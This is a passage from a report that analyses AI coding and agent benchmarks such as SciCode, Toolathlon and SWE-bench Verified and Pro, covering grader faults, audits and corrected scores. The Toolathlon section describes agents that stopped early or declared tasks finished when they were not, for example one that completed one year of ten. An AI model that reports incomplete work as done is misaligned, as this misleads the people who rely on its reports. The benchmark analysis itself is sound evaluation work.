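| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 95.1% | 6 | 90.6% |

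Gemini failed eight steps, each in a different problem, while GPT-5.5 failed fourteen steps across six problems. The same results therefore put Gemini ahead by steps solved and GPT-5.5 ahead by problems solved. Neither order is secure, because each model was run only once and the gaps are small.

Whole problems are closer to what a scientist needs, because a simulation with one wrong function is usually useless. But they give a coarse scale, since each problem is worth 1.54 points. The top score on Princeton's leaderboard, 9.23%, is 6 solved problems, and 6.15% is 4. The standard error of the top score is about 3.6 points, which is larger than the gap between those two scores. None of the 33 entries solved more than 6 problems, and eight solved none.

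A difference of a few problems can put the entries in an unexpected order. The small model o4-mini, at its low setting, solved 6 problems with the *Scicode Zero Shot Agent*, which answers without tools, but 4 and 3 with two other harnesses. GPT-5 solved 4. At Berkeley Lab, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18.5% normally and 16.9% at high effort, a difference of one problem. These differences are not good evidence that o4-mini is better than GPT-5 at scientific code, or that extra effort made Opus worse.

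Counting steps gives a finer scale because each step is worth only 0.35 percentage points. SciCode's *Leaderboard*, which Tian and colleagues maintain, shows both scores, and this is probably the best solution. In the January 2025 copy, OpenAI's o1-preview leads, solving 7.7% of the problems and 28.5% of the steps.

### The faults behind SciCode's low scores

By mid-2026 the leading models had stalled at solving about 60% of SciCode's steps. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% on the Artificial Analysis list, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56%, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Either models had stopped getting better at scientific code, or the test could no longer measure their improvement.

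Hu and colleagues went through all 65 test problems, worked out the correct results again, and had a second reviewer check every fault they found. They counted 263 faults, of which 192 cause the grader to reject correct work. The 192 affect 155 of the 287 steps they kept and 58 of the 64 problems. A model that passed only the unaffected steps would score 46%. Some examples:

- **An unstated convention.** One problem splits a matrix into two factors. Two standard versions of the method give opposite signs in the last column, and both are valid. The prompt didn't say which to use, and the grader accepted only one.
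- **A wrong reference answer.** In another problem, the reference code had a plus and a minus sign mixed up, so a model with the right formula failed.
- **Excessive precision.** Some tests required agreement to about one part in 10¹⁵. Ordinary rounding can cause a larger difference between two correct programs.
- **Dependence on random numbers.** A simulation of a helium atom had to reproduce the results of one particular random sequence. The corrected test checks whether the average energy is close to the known value.

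Tian and colleagues had at least two scientists from the same field and one from another review each problem, and they also had GPT-4 attempt it. But 150 of the 192 faults take specialist knowledge to recognise, and a convention that seems obvious to everyone in a field is easy to leave out of the instructions.

Hu and colleagues then ran twelve models on the original and the corrected problems with the same harness and with background text. Six of them are shown here:

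| Model | Steps: original | Steps: corrected | Problems: original | Problems: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |

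All twelve models scored higher on the corrected problems than on the originals, by at least 29 points when graded by step and at least 53 when graded by whole problem. The rankings also changed, with Kimi K3 falling from first to tenth by step and Seed 2.1 Pro from first to sixth by whole problem.

The corrections might have made the problems easier. Hu and colleagues say they added only information that a well-posed problem needs, and they also tightened eight tests that were too lenient. For four models, they traced all 164 newly passed steps to a documented correction, which is strong evidence that the corrections caused the gains. Some added sentences may also have helped with the science, and nobody outside the team reviewed the changes. Still, a reference answer with the wrong sign or a result that no method can reproduce is a fault by any standard. SciCode's old average was a poor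 guide to how much scientific code these models could write.

Models already come close to saturating the corrected version when they get the background text. Without it, the share of problems GPT-5.5 solves drops from 90.6% to 65.6%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's share drops from 87.5% to 51.6%. Some of these failures come from missing facts. In a problem about light scattering off layers of electrons, the models used half the correct change in momentum. In another problem, the prompt specified an unusual version of an equation, but all three models that Hu and colleagues examined replaced it with the textbook version. Repeating the unusual version in the background text, just before the model wrote the code, prevented this.

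### Current use and harder replacements

Developers were still reporting SciCode scores in 2026. Hu and colleagues cite Google's February documentation for Gemini 3.1 Pro and ByteDance's June announcement of Seed 2.1. In September, Artificial Analysis found another grading problem. Its 60-second limit per test script was failing correct but slow code, so it raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the models. In October it removed SciCode from its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks, and added Terminal-Bench-Science, in which an agent works on 70 scientific tasks through a command line.

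Other newer benchmarks also take their tasks from existing scientific software. *SciCodePile* (2026) combines a large collection of scientific code with runnable tests from real repositories. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies SWE-bench's approach to science, with 119 tasks from 98 repositories in 20 fields. An agent gets a whole program, averaging about 80,600 lines, and has to repair or extend it.

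One task involves bedtools2, a program that compares stretches of DNA. A fragment of genetic code can match a reference in several separate blocks. The program should add up the overlap of all the blocks before deciding whether the fragment counts as a match, so a repair that judges each block separately is wrong. The agent can run public tests while it works. After it submits, the grader runs private tests that apply the same scientific principle to other cases, and the task counts as solved only if all of them pass.

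| Model | Public tests, average score | Private tests, average score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.6% | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 75.6% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.3% | 66.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.6% | 51.8% | 14.3% |

Models score almost the same on the public tests because an agent can keep editing its code until it passes. Here too, the ranking depends on how results are counted. GPT-5.6 Sol has a slightly higher average on the private tests than Claude Opus 5 but solves nine fewer tasks.

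The top score of 47.9% may overstate how much room models have to improve, since SciCode's scores also suggested plenty of room before anyone checked its answers. Xu and colleagues inspected every task by hand and attribute the failures they analysed to causes such as wrong scientific assumptions and incomplete repairs. An audit by outside specialists would make that more convincing. Coverage of the 20 claimed fields is also uneven, because six have a single task each and at least seven of the 11 physics tasks come from one program for plasma research.

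Scientific background was less useful in these repositories than in SciCode. On 91 tasks where Xu and colleagues could remove the background, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 21 with it and 15 without, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with it and 33 without. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop could easily be chance, since it solved 8 tasks only with the background and 12 only without it. After reading some of those attempts, Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent given an explanation in the prompt can settle on it too early and stop investigating the code.

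## Toolathlon: long tasks across many applications

Toolathlon grades the results an agent leaves in ordinary software, such as marks in a course system or rows in a spreadsheet, while SWE-bench, DS-1000 and SciCode grade code. When Li and colleagues published Toolathlon in October 2025, the best model passed 38.6% of its attempts. By July 2026 the best Claude model scored 80.6%, but on a revised version of the tasks. Nearly half of the apparent rise may come from the revision and other changes in the set-up rather than from better models.

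### Applications, tools and starting data

The agent reaches the applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to other software. Each application has an MCP server, a small program that gives the model a list of actions, such as searching a mailbox or adding a calendar entry. When the model requests an action, the server carries it out and returns the result. The benchmark counts each action as a tool, for a total of 604, and each server as an application, for a total of 32. Many of the servers connect to well-known products such as Google Calendar and Notion, but others provide a file browser, a command line or a PDF reader.

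Toolathlon has 604 tools, but for each task Li and colleagues give the agent only the servers that are useful for it, always fewer than ten. Each server comes with its full set of tools, so the agent still has between 28 and 128 to choose from, and 70 on average. Toolathlon therefore tests whether an agent can pick the right action within a few relevant applications, not whether it can work out which of 32 applications to open.

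In 72 of the 108 tasks, the agent starts with realistic data, such as a course with dozens of students or a folder that mixes useful and irrelevant files. Setting this up in Gmail would mean registering hundreds of Google accounts for every user of the benchmark and resetting the inbox before each run. So the evaluators run open-source programs on their own computers, such as Poste.io for email and WooCommerce instead of Shopify for online shops. Google Sheets, Notion and some others are the real online services. A few tasks depend on facts that change, such as train times or NVIDIA's current shareholders, so the grading script looks up the correct answer when it runs.

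The instructions are deliberately brief. In one task, the user asks for security audit results in the "Week3" sheet of a spreadsheet without describing the format, so the agent has to open the sheets for the first two weeks and copy their layout. In another, the user asks the agent to update a personal web page from emails about accepted research papers, and the agent has to find the right repository and files. People write requests like this at work, but the script that checks the result can only accept outcomes its writer thought of. Each task therefore needs a single reasonable reading, which is hard to guarantee.

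### Marking homework, step by step

A run of the homework-marking task goes roughly like this:

1. A set-up script fills a Canvas course with students and a mailbox with their submissions.
2. The agent gets a paragraph of instructions. They point to a file with the homework's requirements and a table of the students' Canvas numbers.
3. The agent finds each student's latest submission, runs the Python file and enters a 10 or a 0 in Canvas.
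4. It declares the task finished, which ends the run immediately. It can't ask the teacher anything along the way, because its general instructions tell it to handle every situation alone.
5. The grading script compares the final state with the correct one.

The task is difficult because the agent must handle every student's work without a mistake to get any credit. The individual steps are easy for a model that can write software. The instructions are also somewhat ambiguous. The agent is supposed to run each file "to check for errors" and give a 10 if the file is correct, but a program can run without an error message and still not meet the homework requirements. A careful agent would read those requirements too, though under the instructions this is only something it "could" do.

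### Checks before release

The researchers and senior undergraduates in computer science who built Toolathlon also found or wrote its tasks. Each task took four to six hours to get working. Five or six of the more experienced authors then reviewed and revised the tasks, which took about five hours per task in each round, or some 540 hours per round for all 108. Another round of cross-checking and bug fixing across the whole benchmark followed. This is far more work per task than in DS-1000, whose 1,000 problems took 1,200 hours in total.

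Even after that, the tasks needed revision. Li and colleagues opened a public log of updates and common issues in December 2025 and released a revised version in 2026. Errors in tasks like these can come from the instructions, the starting data, the 32 servers, the grading script or the outside services. The reviewers were also computer scientists checking tasks about finance, personnel and online retail. In SciCode, most of the faults that made the grader reject correct work took specialist knowledge to recognise, and Toolathlon's reviewers could have missed similar faults.

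### First results

Li and colleagues ran 17 models or settings three times each in October 2025. These are eight of them:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 38.6% | 51.9% | 20.4% | 20.2 |
| GPT-5 | 30.6% | 43.5% | 16.7% | 18.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 29.9% | 41.7% | 17.6% | 27.3 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 29.0% | 42.6% | 16.7% | 19.0 |
| Grok 4 | 27.5% | 38.9% | 16.7% | 20.3 |
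| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 20.1% | 27.8% | 12.0% | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 21.3% | 2.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.7% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 8.3 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's eight-point lead is notable even with a standard error of about four points on its own score. The order just below it means little, because GPT-5 is ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet by only two successes in 324 attempts, and the two change places if each of the benchmark's seven subject areas counts equally.

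GPT-5 did no better when it spent more effort on reasoning. Li and colleagues infer from this that agents gain more from exploring the applications than from thinking longer. This is weak evidence, since the two settings differ by only five successes. GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting led their leaderboard in March 2026, with 54.6%.

The failed runs are more informative than the ranking. One task was to go through the work of more than ten developers and enter their tasks in Notion. Claude 4 Sonnet entered 91 rows instead of 116 and scored zero. Grok Code Fast 1 had to analyse pop charts for every year of the 1940s. It finished 1940, explained that the user could repeat the steps for the other nine years, and declared the job done after 66 turns. DeepSeek V3.1 correctly identified a dataset's licence but never updated the dataset's web page. The tool it had been using couldn't edit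 the page. The instructions pointed to an access token that would have let it make the edit with a short program, but it didn't write one.

Only the last of these has much to do with programming, and even there the missing program was simple. A model that codes well can therefore score low on Toolathlon if it skips items or stops too soon.

### More turns did not always mean harder tasks

Li and colleagues describe their tasks as "long-horizon", meaning that an agent needs many steps to complete them. They measure length in turns, where a turn is one model reply and the tool calls in it. By their count, Claude 4 Sonnet took 26.8 turns per task on Toolathlon, compared with 18.5 on MCPMark and 5.4 on LiveMCP-101, two other benchmarks for agents that use MCP tools.

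If length makes the tasks hard, success rates should fall as the number of turns rises. The Toolathlon paper tested this by averaging the turns for each task over all the models and using those averages to sort the tasks into three groups of 36. Models generally did best on the group with the fewest turns. However, the middle and longest groups did not differ significantly in difficulty, and both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 scored higher on the longest tasks than on the middle ones.

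One reason could be that turns measure how long the models worked, not how much work the task needed. A model that gives up early makes a long task look short. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped after 8.3 turns on average and solved almost nothing. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that models may end a task before they have explored enough. An efficient agent can also make a long task look short by writing one Python program that processes fifty files in a single turn.

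Two of Claude 4 Sonnet's runs show how little the length of a run can affect whether it succeeds. In one, Claude read a set of résumés, filled in a hiring table and sent rejection emails to candidates whose positions were closed. It made 45 tool calls and got everything right. In the other, it had to find the best of ten saved versions of an AI model and publish it with a description page. It made 47 tool calls, fixed errors in the test code and chose the right version, but failed the task because it didn't upload the images that the page displays.

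Agents also seem to do worse when they have to read more text. Depending on the model, between 15% and 35% of runs included a tool result too long to show in full, such as the code of a large web page. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, although the tasks were often as simple as comparing prices.

Toolathlon can fairly be called "long-horizon" because of how agents spend their time on it, but a score of 80% doesn't show how long a job an agent can be trusted with. That would require measuring each task's length in a way that doesn't depend on the models, such as by the time a person takes to complete it.

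### The Verified version

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes Toolathlon-Verified as the Toolathlon team's final release, from June 2026. People reviewed the instructions, correct answers and grading scripts, and the team published complete records of runs by eight models so that others could check their own set-ups. The task list in EvalScope's *Toolathlon Official Service Wrapper*, a program that submits models to the official evaluation service, still has 108 entries. So the team seems to have repaired faulty tasks and kept the number the same, whereas OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by removing tasks. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks changed.

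Anthropic reports that a small number of defects remain in the graders, including a correct answer that refers to a repository that has since been renamed. It left these alone because they affect every model equally. That is reasonable for comparing models, but even a perfect agent might not reach 100%. Human review can't rule out problems like the renamed repository, because parts of Toolathlon depend on live services, unlike SWE-bench tasks, which use a stored copy of old code. A Toolathlon task that worked in June can break in July. To limit this, Anthropic used a stored snapshot of the financial data and kept the software that the tasks run in at fixed versions.

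Anthropic ran four of its models on the Verified tasks in its own harness, three times each, at maximum effort and without its safety filters. It also quotes the official leaderboard's scores for two of those models.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Average turns | Official leaderboard, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% | 23.5 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% | 20.4 | 76.2% |
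| Claude Mythos 5 | 79.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% | 19.8 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% | 24.5 | 71.6% |

The top three models are within four successes of each other out of 324 attempts each, which is too close to rank them. The percentages imply that Opus 5 solved 79 tasks in all three runs, 15 in one or two, and 14 in none. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 34 tasks in some runs but not others. Newer models are probably more consistent, but clearer instructions and better graders could also reduce the number of mixed results.

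Anthropic attributes the whole gap to the leaderboard, roughly three points, to runs for which the official harness produced no record. The leaderboard counts these runs as failures. There were 11 among 324 for Opus 4.8 and 8 for Sonnet 5. Excluding them raises the official scores to about 78.9% and 73.4%, which closes 2.7 of the 3.7 points for Opus 4.8 and 1.8 of the 3.1 for Sonnet 5. The missing records therefore explain most of the gap, and the remaining point or so could easily be chance.

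### Comparing scores from the two versions

Opus 4.8 has a score on each version. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists it at 59.9% under the original name, the highest of 20 scores, all self-reported. On Verified, it gets 76.2% on the official leaderboard and 79.9% in Anthropic's harness. Since the model is the same, the corrected tasks are the obvious explanation for the difference of 16 to 20 points, but the harness and effort setting may also have differed, and nobody has published a comparison that changes only the tasks.

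Scores from the original and Verified versions therefore shouldn't appear in the same ranking or on the same trend line. On the original version, the best score rose from 38.6% in October 2025 to 54.6% in March 2026, and then to 59.9% with Opus 4.8. That is a gain of 21 points, about half the 42 points found by subtracting 38.6% from Opus 5's Verified score of 80.6%.

Even scores on the same version may not be comparable. On the March leaderboard, Li and colleagues list Claude 4.6 Opus at 47.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 48.8%, but Claude ran in Anthropic's own agent software and Gemini in the default harness. The gap is so small that the choice of harness alone could have decided which model scored higher.

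## Audits of the tasks and their tests

A grader can fail correct work, which makes the score too low, or pass incorrect work, which makes it too high. The standard error doesn't account for either error. The only way to find these errors is to examine the tasks, and people who audited SWE-bench Verified and Pro found many of both kinds.

### Correct patches that fail: OpenAI's audit of Verified

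In February 2026 OpenAI examined the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault that any of them reported. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or human.

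| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for things the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user wanted the diagrams to show type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the issue, and the tests import it by name. If a patch draws the diagrams correctly but gives its function another name, the test file crashes on the import and the patch fails.

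The example of a wide test comes from SymPy. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder after division by p. A user reported that it sometimes missed the answer zero. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also fixed two other reported problems. The tests cover all three problems, but the task description mentions only the missing zero. OpenAI saw models fix that problem correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

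Both tasks had passed the 2024 review. A reviewer who can see the human fix may not notice how much of it a solver would have to guess.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 struggled with them. Tasks whose tests reject correct work are naturally overrepresented in such a sample, so the figure can't be extended to all of Verified. The 82 faulty tasks the audit identified are 16.4% of the full 500. The 362 unaudited tasks probably include few tests that reject good patches, since o3 passed them consistently. They could still include many tests that accept bad patches, which a sample of tasks that a model fails is poorly suited to finding.

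Epoch AI found faults unrelated to the instructions, such as tests that need network access and projects whose code doesn't work with the specified versions of other software. Developers have often left such tasks out, so OpenAI's score for GPT-5 covered 477 tasks and Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 489. Leaving them out has little effect on the average. GPT-5 Mini's score on one SWE-bench leaderboard would change from 59.9% to 59.8% without the tasks that Epoch AI excludes.

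### OpenAI's audit of Pro

OpenAI recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified in February, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation in July. This second audit covered the 731 public tasks and started with a different filter. An automated program read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways:

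- AI agents inspected the code, ran the tests and looked at why models had failed. They did this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch before they saw the program's analysis. This review judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

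OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. OpenAI sorts the faults into four main kinds: overly strict tests, descriptions that leave out something the tests require, tests that check too little of the requested feature, and descriptions that mislead the solver.

Two SWE-bench Pro tasks have seriously flawed tests. In one, from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address. The tests supply an email address anyway, so they never check the main request. In the other, from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests preserve a bug in the original code. They expect the condition "is not one of" to be false for a value that isn't on the list, so a correct implementation fails.

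The engineers and the agents agreed fairly well on the kind of fault, with an overlap of 74%. They differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). Either the agents missed weak tests or the engineers had a stricter idea of what a test should cover.

The estimate could be too low because neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. The engineers' figure could also be too high, because they saw only flagged tasks and we can't tell how often they would have called an ordinary task broken. Mixing in a few dozen unflagged tasks without telling the reviewers would have answered both questions.

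Deng and colleagues say they also had a professional software engineer review each SWE-bench Pro problem, clarify its description, remove ambiguous tests and confirm that it was solvable. They gave solvers the lists of requirements and function names described earlier, which should have prevented faults like the Pylint one. OpenAI still found overly strict tests in Pro. One reviewer per task seems too few when programmers wrote the original tests to check their own changes.

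Scale AI has published a revised Pro, called V2. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which presents a new model from the AI company Reflection, describes a 51-task "HARD" subset of it. Scale AI excluded ambiguous tasks, then kept those that at least two of five reference model families had failed. Two models have scores on both this subset and the original public set:

| Model | Original Pro, 731 tasks | V2 HARD, 51 tasks |
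|---|---|---|
| Beam | 66.1% | 76.5% |
| Inkling | 54.3% | 56.9% |

Both models did better on the subset, one slightly and the other clearly, even though it was chosen for difficulty. This is consistent with the idea that many failures on the original Pro came from faults in the benchmark, but the evidence is weak because the standard error on 51 tasks is about 6 or 7 points. Either way, V2 scores don't belong on the same trend line as original Pro scores. The HARD subset may also not stay useful for long, since Kimi K3 already solves 45 of the 51 tasks (88.2%).

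### Wrong patches that pass

Auditors have to write better tests and run old patches through them to find wrong patches that pass. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to find the right place in a project's test files and write additional tests there. The researchers then ran these tests on the gold patch and on AI patches that had already passed the original tests. If an AI patch behaved differently from the gold patch, two of the researchers looked at the code and decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

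One case involves seaborn, a package for drawing charts. A user wanted a curve-fitting function to handle missing data, and the project's test used data with gaps in both the x and y values. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removed the gaps from x and y separately, then stopped with an error if the two lists differed in length. The patch passed the original test but failed the new one, in which only x had a gap, a common situation in real data.

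Yu, Zhu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. Of the patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 of 584 were wrong in Verified and 170 of 599 in Lite.

They also found that the grading software, which reads test results from a text log, misread entries that ran over more than one line and sometimes took a comment for the name of a test. This had corrupted the list of required tests in 54.2% of Verified tasks, but correcting the lists exposed only 79 more wrong patches in Verified, across all 45 systems on the leaderboard.

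With both corrections, 11 of the 45 Verified entries and 18 of the 44 Lite entries changed rank. Amazon's agent, in first place, fell from 55.0% to 53.6% because seven of its patches were wrong. The second-place agent, devlo, had three wrong patches and fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, tying with Amazon's.

These numbers are probably too low. The method compares a passing patch with the gold patch, so it couldn't test the 18% of Verified tasks that no agent had solved. GPT-4o was also fairly weak at writing tests by later standards.

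Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, a later project with the same first author, tried much harder to break the tests:

1. A language model writes new tests from the issue, the gold patch and the project's existing tests.
2. A model looks for new tests that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A program works out which lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them. The model writes more tests for any of these lines that the tests don't yet run.
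4. A model writes "mutants", altered versions of the gold patch with subtle mistakes that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant really is wrong. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, a model adds a test to catch it. If the new tests reject a mutant that is actually correct, a model loosens them.

The researchers strengthened the tests for 50.2% of Verified tasks in this way. They then regraded 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. Scores fell by 14.56 points on average. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. They also tried the method on 150 Pro tasks and could strengthen the tests for a similar share, so harder tasks don't seem to have better tests.

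One group of rejected patches comes from a Django task about opening a PostgreSQL database from the command line. The issue asks for code that supplies the password through an environment variable, a setting that one program passes to another. These settings must be text, so the human fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five AI patches skip the conversion, so they work with an ordinary password but fail if someone has entered the password as a number.

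A maintainer would probably want to know about this. But the issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so OpenAI's reviewers might have called the new test too wide. The safeguards against overly strict tests also rely mostly on language models' judgement, whereas people made the final decision in the earlier study. The 19.78% is therefore best understood as the share of patches that fail in some case the human fix handles, and those cases range from very important to trivial.

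Yu, Cao and colleagues say they strengthened 25 times as many tasks as the earlier method did, but they credit it with only 10 tasks in Verified. The earlier paper reports 26, which makes the ratio about 10. That is still a big difference, and it shows how much the number of patches found to be "wrong" depends on how thoroughly someone checks them.

### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI auditor, running on Claude Opus 4.7, that can work on almost any benchmark with an automatic check. The auditor reads a task's instructions, correct answer and tests, then estimates whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given only the instructions, could reliably produce work that the tests accept. If they couldn't, the task counts as faulty. Difficulty alone is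 not a fault. A fault is major if no amount of expertise would supply what the instructions leave out, and minor if a competent person could work it out with some digging.

The auditor found major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The tasks came from 168 benchmarks in fields ranging from medicine to mathematics. Major faults affected 14.1% of coding tasks and 20.6% of agent and tool-use tasks, compared with more than 40% of tasks in medicine and in safety.

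| Benchmark | Tasks | Major faults | Only minor faults | OpenAI's count of broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 21 (4.2%) | 36 (7.2%) | 82 (16.4%) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 12 (4.0%) | 30 (10.0%) | |
| SWE-bench Pro, public | 731 | 85 (11.6%) | 142 (19.4%) | 200 or 249 (27.4% or 34.1%) |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 44 (40.7%) | 47 (43.5%) | |

Both audits rated SWE-bench Pro much worse than SWE-bench Verified. The auditor's counts are lower than OpenAI's, possibly because the auditor only read the files in this part of the study, while OpenAI started from tasks and attempts that had gone wrong. The auditor did flag both the Pylint and SymPy tasks as having major problems without searching the web.

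The audit found faults in all but 17 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks. Wang and colleagues give costs at May 2026 prices, which suggests that they audited the original tasks and not the Toolathlon team's corrected release from June. If the 44 tasks with major faults had been impossible, no model could have scored above 59.3% on the original version. LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 59.9% on that version. The near match may well be a coincidence, because a major fault doesn't always make a task impossible and some of the auditor's findings will be wrong. Still, it supports the view that better tasks explain much of Opus 4.8's higher score on the corrected version.

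The 168 benchmarks don't include DS-1000 or SciCode. Hu and colleagues corrected SciCode and found far more faults than an auditor without specialist knowledge is likely to notice. The DS-1000 error rates given earlier come from its own makers.

In one of several checks on the auditor's accuracy, Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 of its major findings by hand, from 12 prominent benchmarks including Toolathlon and Verified. They fully agreed with 73% of the findings and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% figure held for all major findings, the overall rate of major faults would fall from 25.7% to roughly 19%. This correction is rough because one task can have several findings and the sample was small.

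The auditor misses some faults that people have found. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently corrected 21 faults, and the auditor found 14 of them, or 17 with partial matches. In this test it could also read logs of agents' attempts. That access matters, because on average only 53% of the major faults it found with the logs also counted as major when it worked without them. A single label from this auditor is therefore a good reason to inspect a task, but not enough to justify deleting it.

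Auditing Verified with this method, without logs, cost about $0.42 per task, or about $210 for the whole benchmark, which anyone able to run the benchmark can afford.

### The same patches, graded five ways

Several agents appear in both the *SWE-ABS* and the Wang tables, so readers can compare how each kind of correction affects the same agents' results. The table here shows four of them. Its last two columns leave out tasks that Wang and colleagues' auditor flagged after reading the logs.

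| Agent | Published score | New tests, Yu, Zhu and colleagues | New tests, Yu, Cao and colleagues | Major faults removed, Wang and colleagues | All faults removed, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 77.8% | 62.2% | 83.6% | 90.3% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.8% | 65.4% | 82.3% | 88.3% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 61.2% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
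| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 76.2% | 63.8% | 81.3% | 87.5% |

TRAE's score can range from 62% to 90%, depending on which faults one corrects and how strictly. The four agents' published scores span only two points, so the choice of correction affects a score far more than the choice among these agents does.

The order is more stable, but it still changes. TRAE leads in every column except the strictest one, where it comes third of the four. Removing every flagged task moves the agent Warp from eleventh on the published list to fourth, while removing only the tasks with major faults moves it down to fifteenth.

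The last two columns could be biased, because an auditor that reads failed attempts might simply flag the tasks that agents failed. Removing those tasks would raise scores whether or not they were faulty. Wang and colleagues found that agents had passed a fair number of the flagged tasks, so this simple explanation is unlikely, but the auditor could still be somewhat biased toward flagging tasks that agents failed.

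The two kinds of correction also can't simply cancel out. A system that writes careful patches loses points to narrow tests and gains little from weak ones, while a careless system may do the opposite. The published average would then understate the difference between them.

### Do faulty tasks put a ceiling on the score?

If the 82 faulty Verified tasks were impossible, no system could solve more than 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. That limit looked plausible in February 2026, when the best published score was 80.9%, but by June Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0%.

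A system that scores 95.0% fails 25 tasks. Even if all 25 are among the 82 faulty ones, the system has passed the other 57. So at least 70% of the faulty tasks can be passed.

This can happen when a solver guesses a hidden requirement. The name `get_annotation`, which the Pylint tests import along with `get_visibility`, fits the project's style, and OpenAI concedes that some models might think to create such a function. It can also happen when a solver does more than the task asks. Someone who rewrites SymPy's `nthroot_mod` thoroughly, instead of patching the one reported case, might well fix the two unreported problems too.

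OpenAI picked tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, including some that it solved in some of its 64 runs. A test that rejects most correct patches can still accept a few. The reviewers could also have been too harsh on some tasks. The SWE-bench team has repaired a number of problems over the years.

The model may also have seen the answer in its training data. OpenAI first suspected contamination because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The score can't be used to tell whether a model had seen the answer or made a good guess.

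The faulty tasks make scores near the top of the scale hard to interpret, but they don't set a fixed limit, and a score above 83.6% doesn't prove cheating. At least 57 of Fable 5's 475 passes, worth 11.4 points, came on tasks where OpenAI's reviewers thought correct work would usually fail. Two systems at 85% and 95% may differ in programming skill, in how well they anticipate what a project's developers would do, or in what they remember.

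Anyone with the list of 82 tasks could settle part of this by calculating each system's score on the other 418. But OpenAI published its findings without the verdict on each task, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. He wants every leaderboard to include an "audit trail" with the review results, the hidden requirements and a second score on any cleaner subset. This request seems modest because the reviewers have already done the work.

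### The auditors' interests

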